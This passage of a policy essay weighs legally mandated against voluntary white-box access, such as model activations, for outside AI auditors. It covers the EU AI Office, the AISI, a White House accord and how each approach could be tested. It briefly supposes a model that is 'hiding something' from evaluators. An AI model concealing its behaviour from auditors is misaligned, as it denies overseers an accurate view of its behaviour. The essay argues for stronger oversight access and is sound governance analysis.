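The drawback of flexible wording is that someone has to decide what access is appropriate. Under the Code of Practice, the company makes the first decision, whereas under the implementing regulation, the Commission decides and has to justify its request by the purpose of the evaluation. Who decides matters more than whether a rule mentions activations by name, because a company with the final say could interpret even a detailed list narrowly, while a regulator with that power could obtain activations under a rule that never mentioned them.

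Some critics believe mandates would mainly benefit the largest companies. AI Central argues that the White House accord describes structures the leading developers already have, so turning it into law would burden only their smaller competitors. This is plausible for board committees and internal audit teams, but less convincing for white-box access, because a developer that publishes its model's weights has already given every auditor that access at almost no extra cost. Providing access would be harder for smaller companies with closed models, but a law could exempt them until their models reached a certain capability.

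A mandate also gives power to whichever body enforces it. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials have distrusted the leading safety evaluators because of their supposed ideological leanings, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An administration with these views could license auditors it liked or use compulsory access to pressure a company it was fighting with. The US centre's lack of a permanent director and its silence since June make this a serious concern. Agreements also offer little protection from political pressure, as AISI found in September, but a company can at least refuse to renew one.

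The argument for mandates is strongest for a narrow right that would let a public body, or auditors it appoints, obtain activations when it has reason to suspect that a model is hiding something. Routine work could continue under agreements, and developers would know that refusing access might bring a formal order. The EU has come closest to this arrangement, but the threat of an order is credible only if the AI Office has staff who can analyse what they receive.

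### Evidence that would favour one or the other

AISI could test the agreements by asking every leading developer for activations from a closed model, on the same terms and for the same purpose, and publishing the answers. If all of them agreed within a few weeks, a law would add little except protection against developers later changing their minds. If most agreed and one or two refused, that would support a legal duty for the companies that refused. If developers generally refused, that would show that agreements can't provide this kind of access, even if they work well for ordinary testing.

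The first evaluation under Article 92 will provide evidence about how well legally mandated access works. The Commission should publish the dates on which it requested access, received it and finished the work, along with any dispute over what access was appropriate. Those dates would show whether it can finish before the model is out of date. A better test would compare its findings with those of evaluators who studied the same model under an agreement. If the Commission found a serious problem because it had received activations that the others had been refused, the case for compulsion would be much stronger. Governments would have reason to fund AISI's approach instead if the other evaluators found just as much, and sooner.

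The White House accord offers an earlier test in January, when journalists and legislators can ask each of the six companies whether it met the deadline for hiring an auditor, who chose the auditor, and whether the auditor could examine the model's internals.
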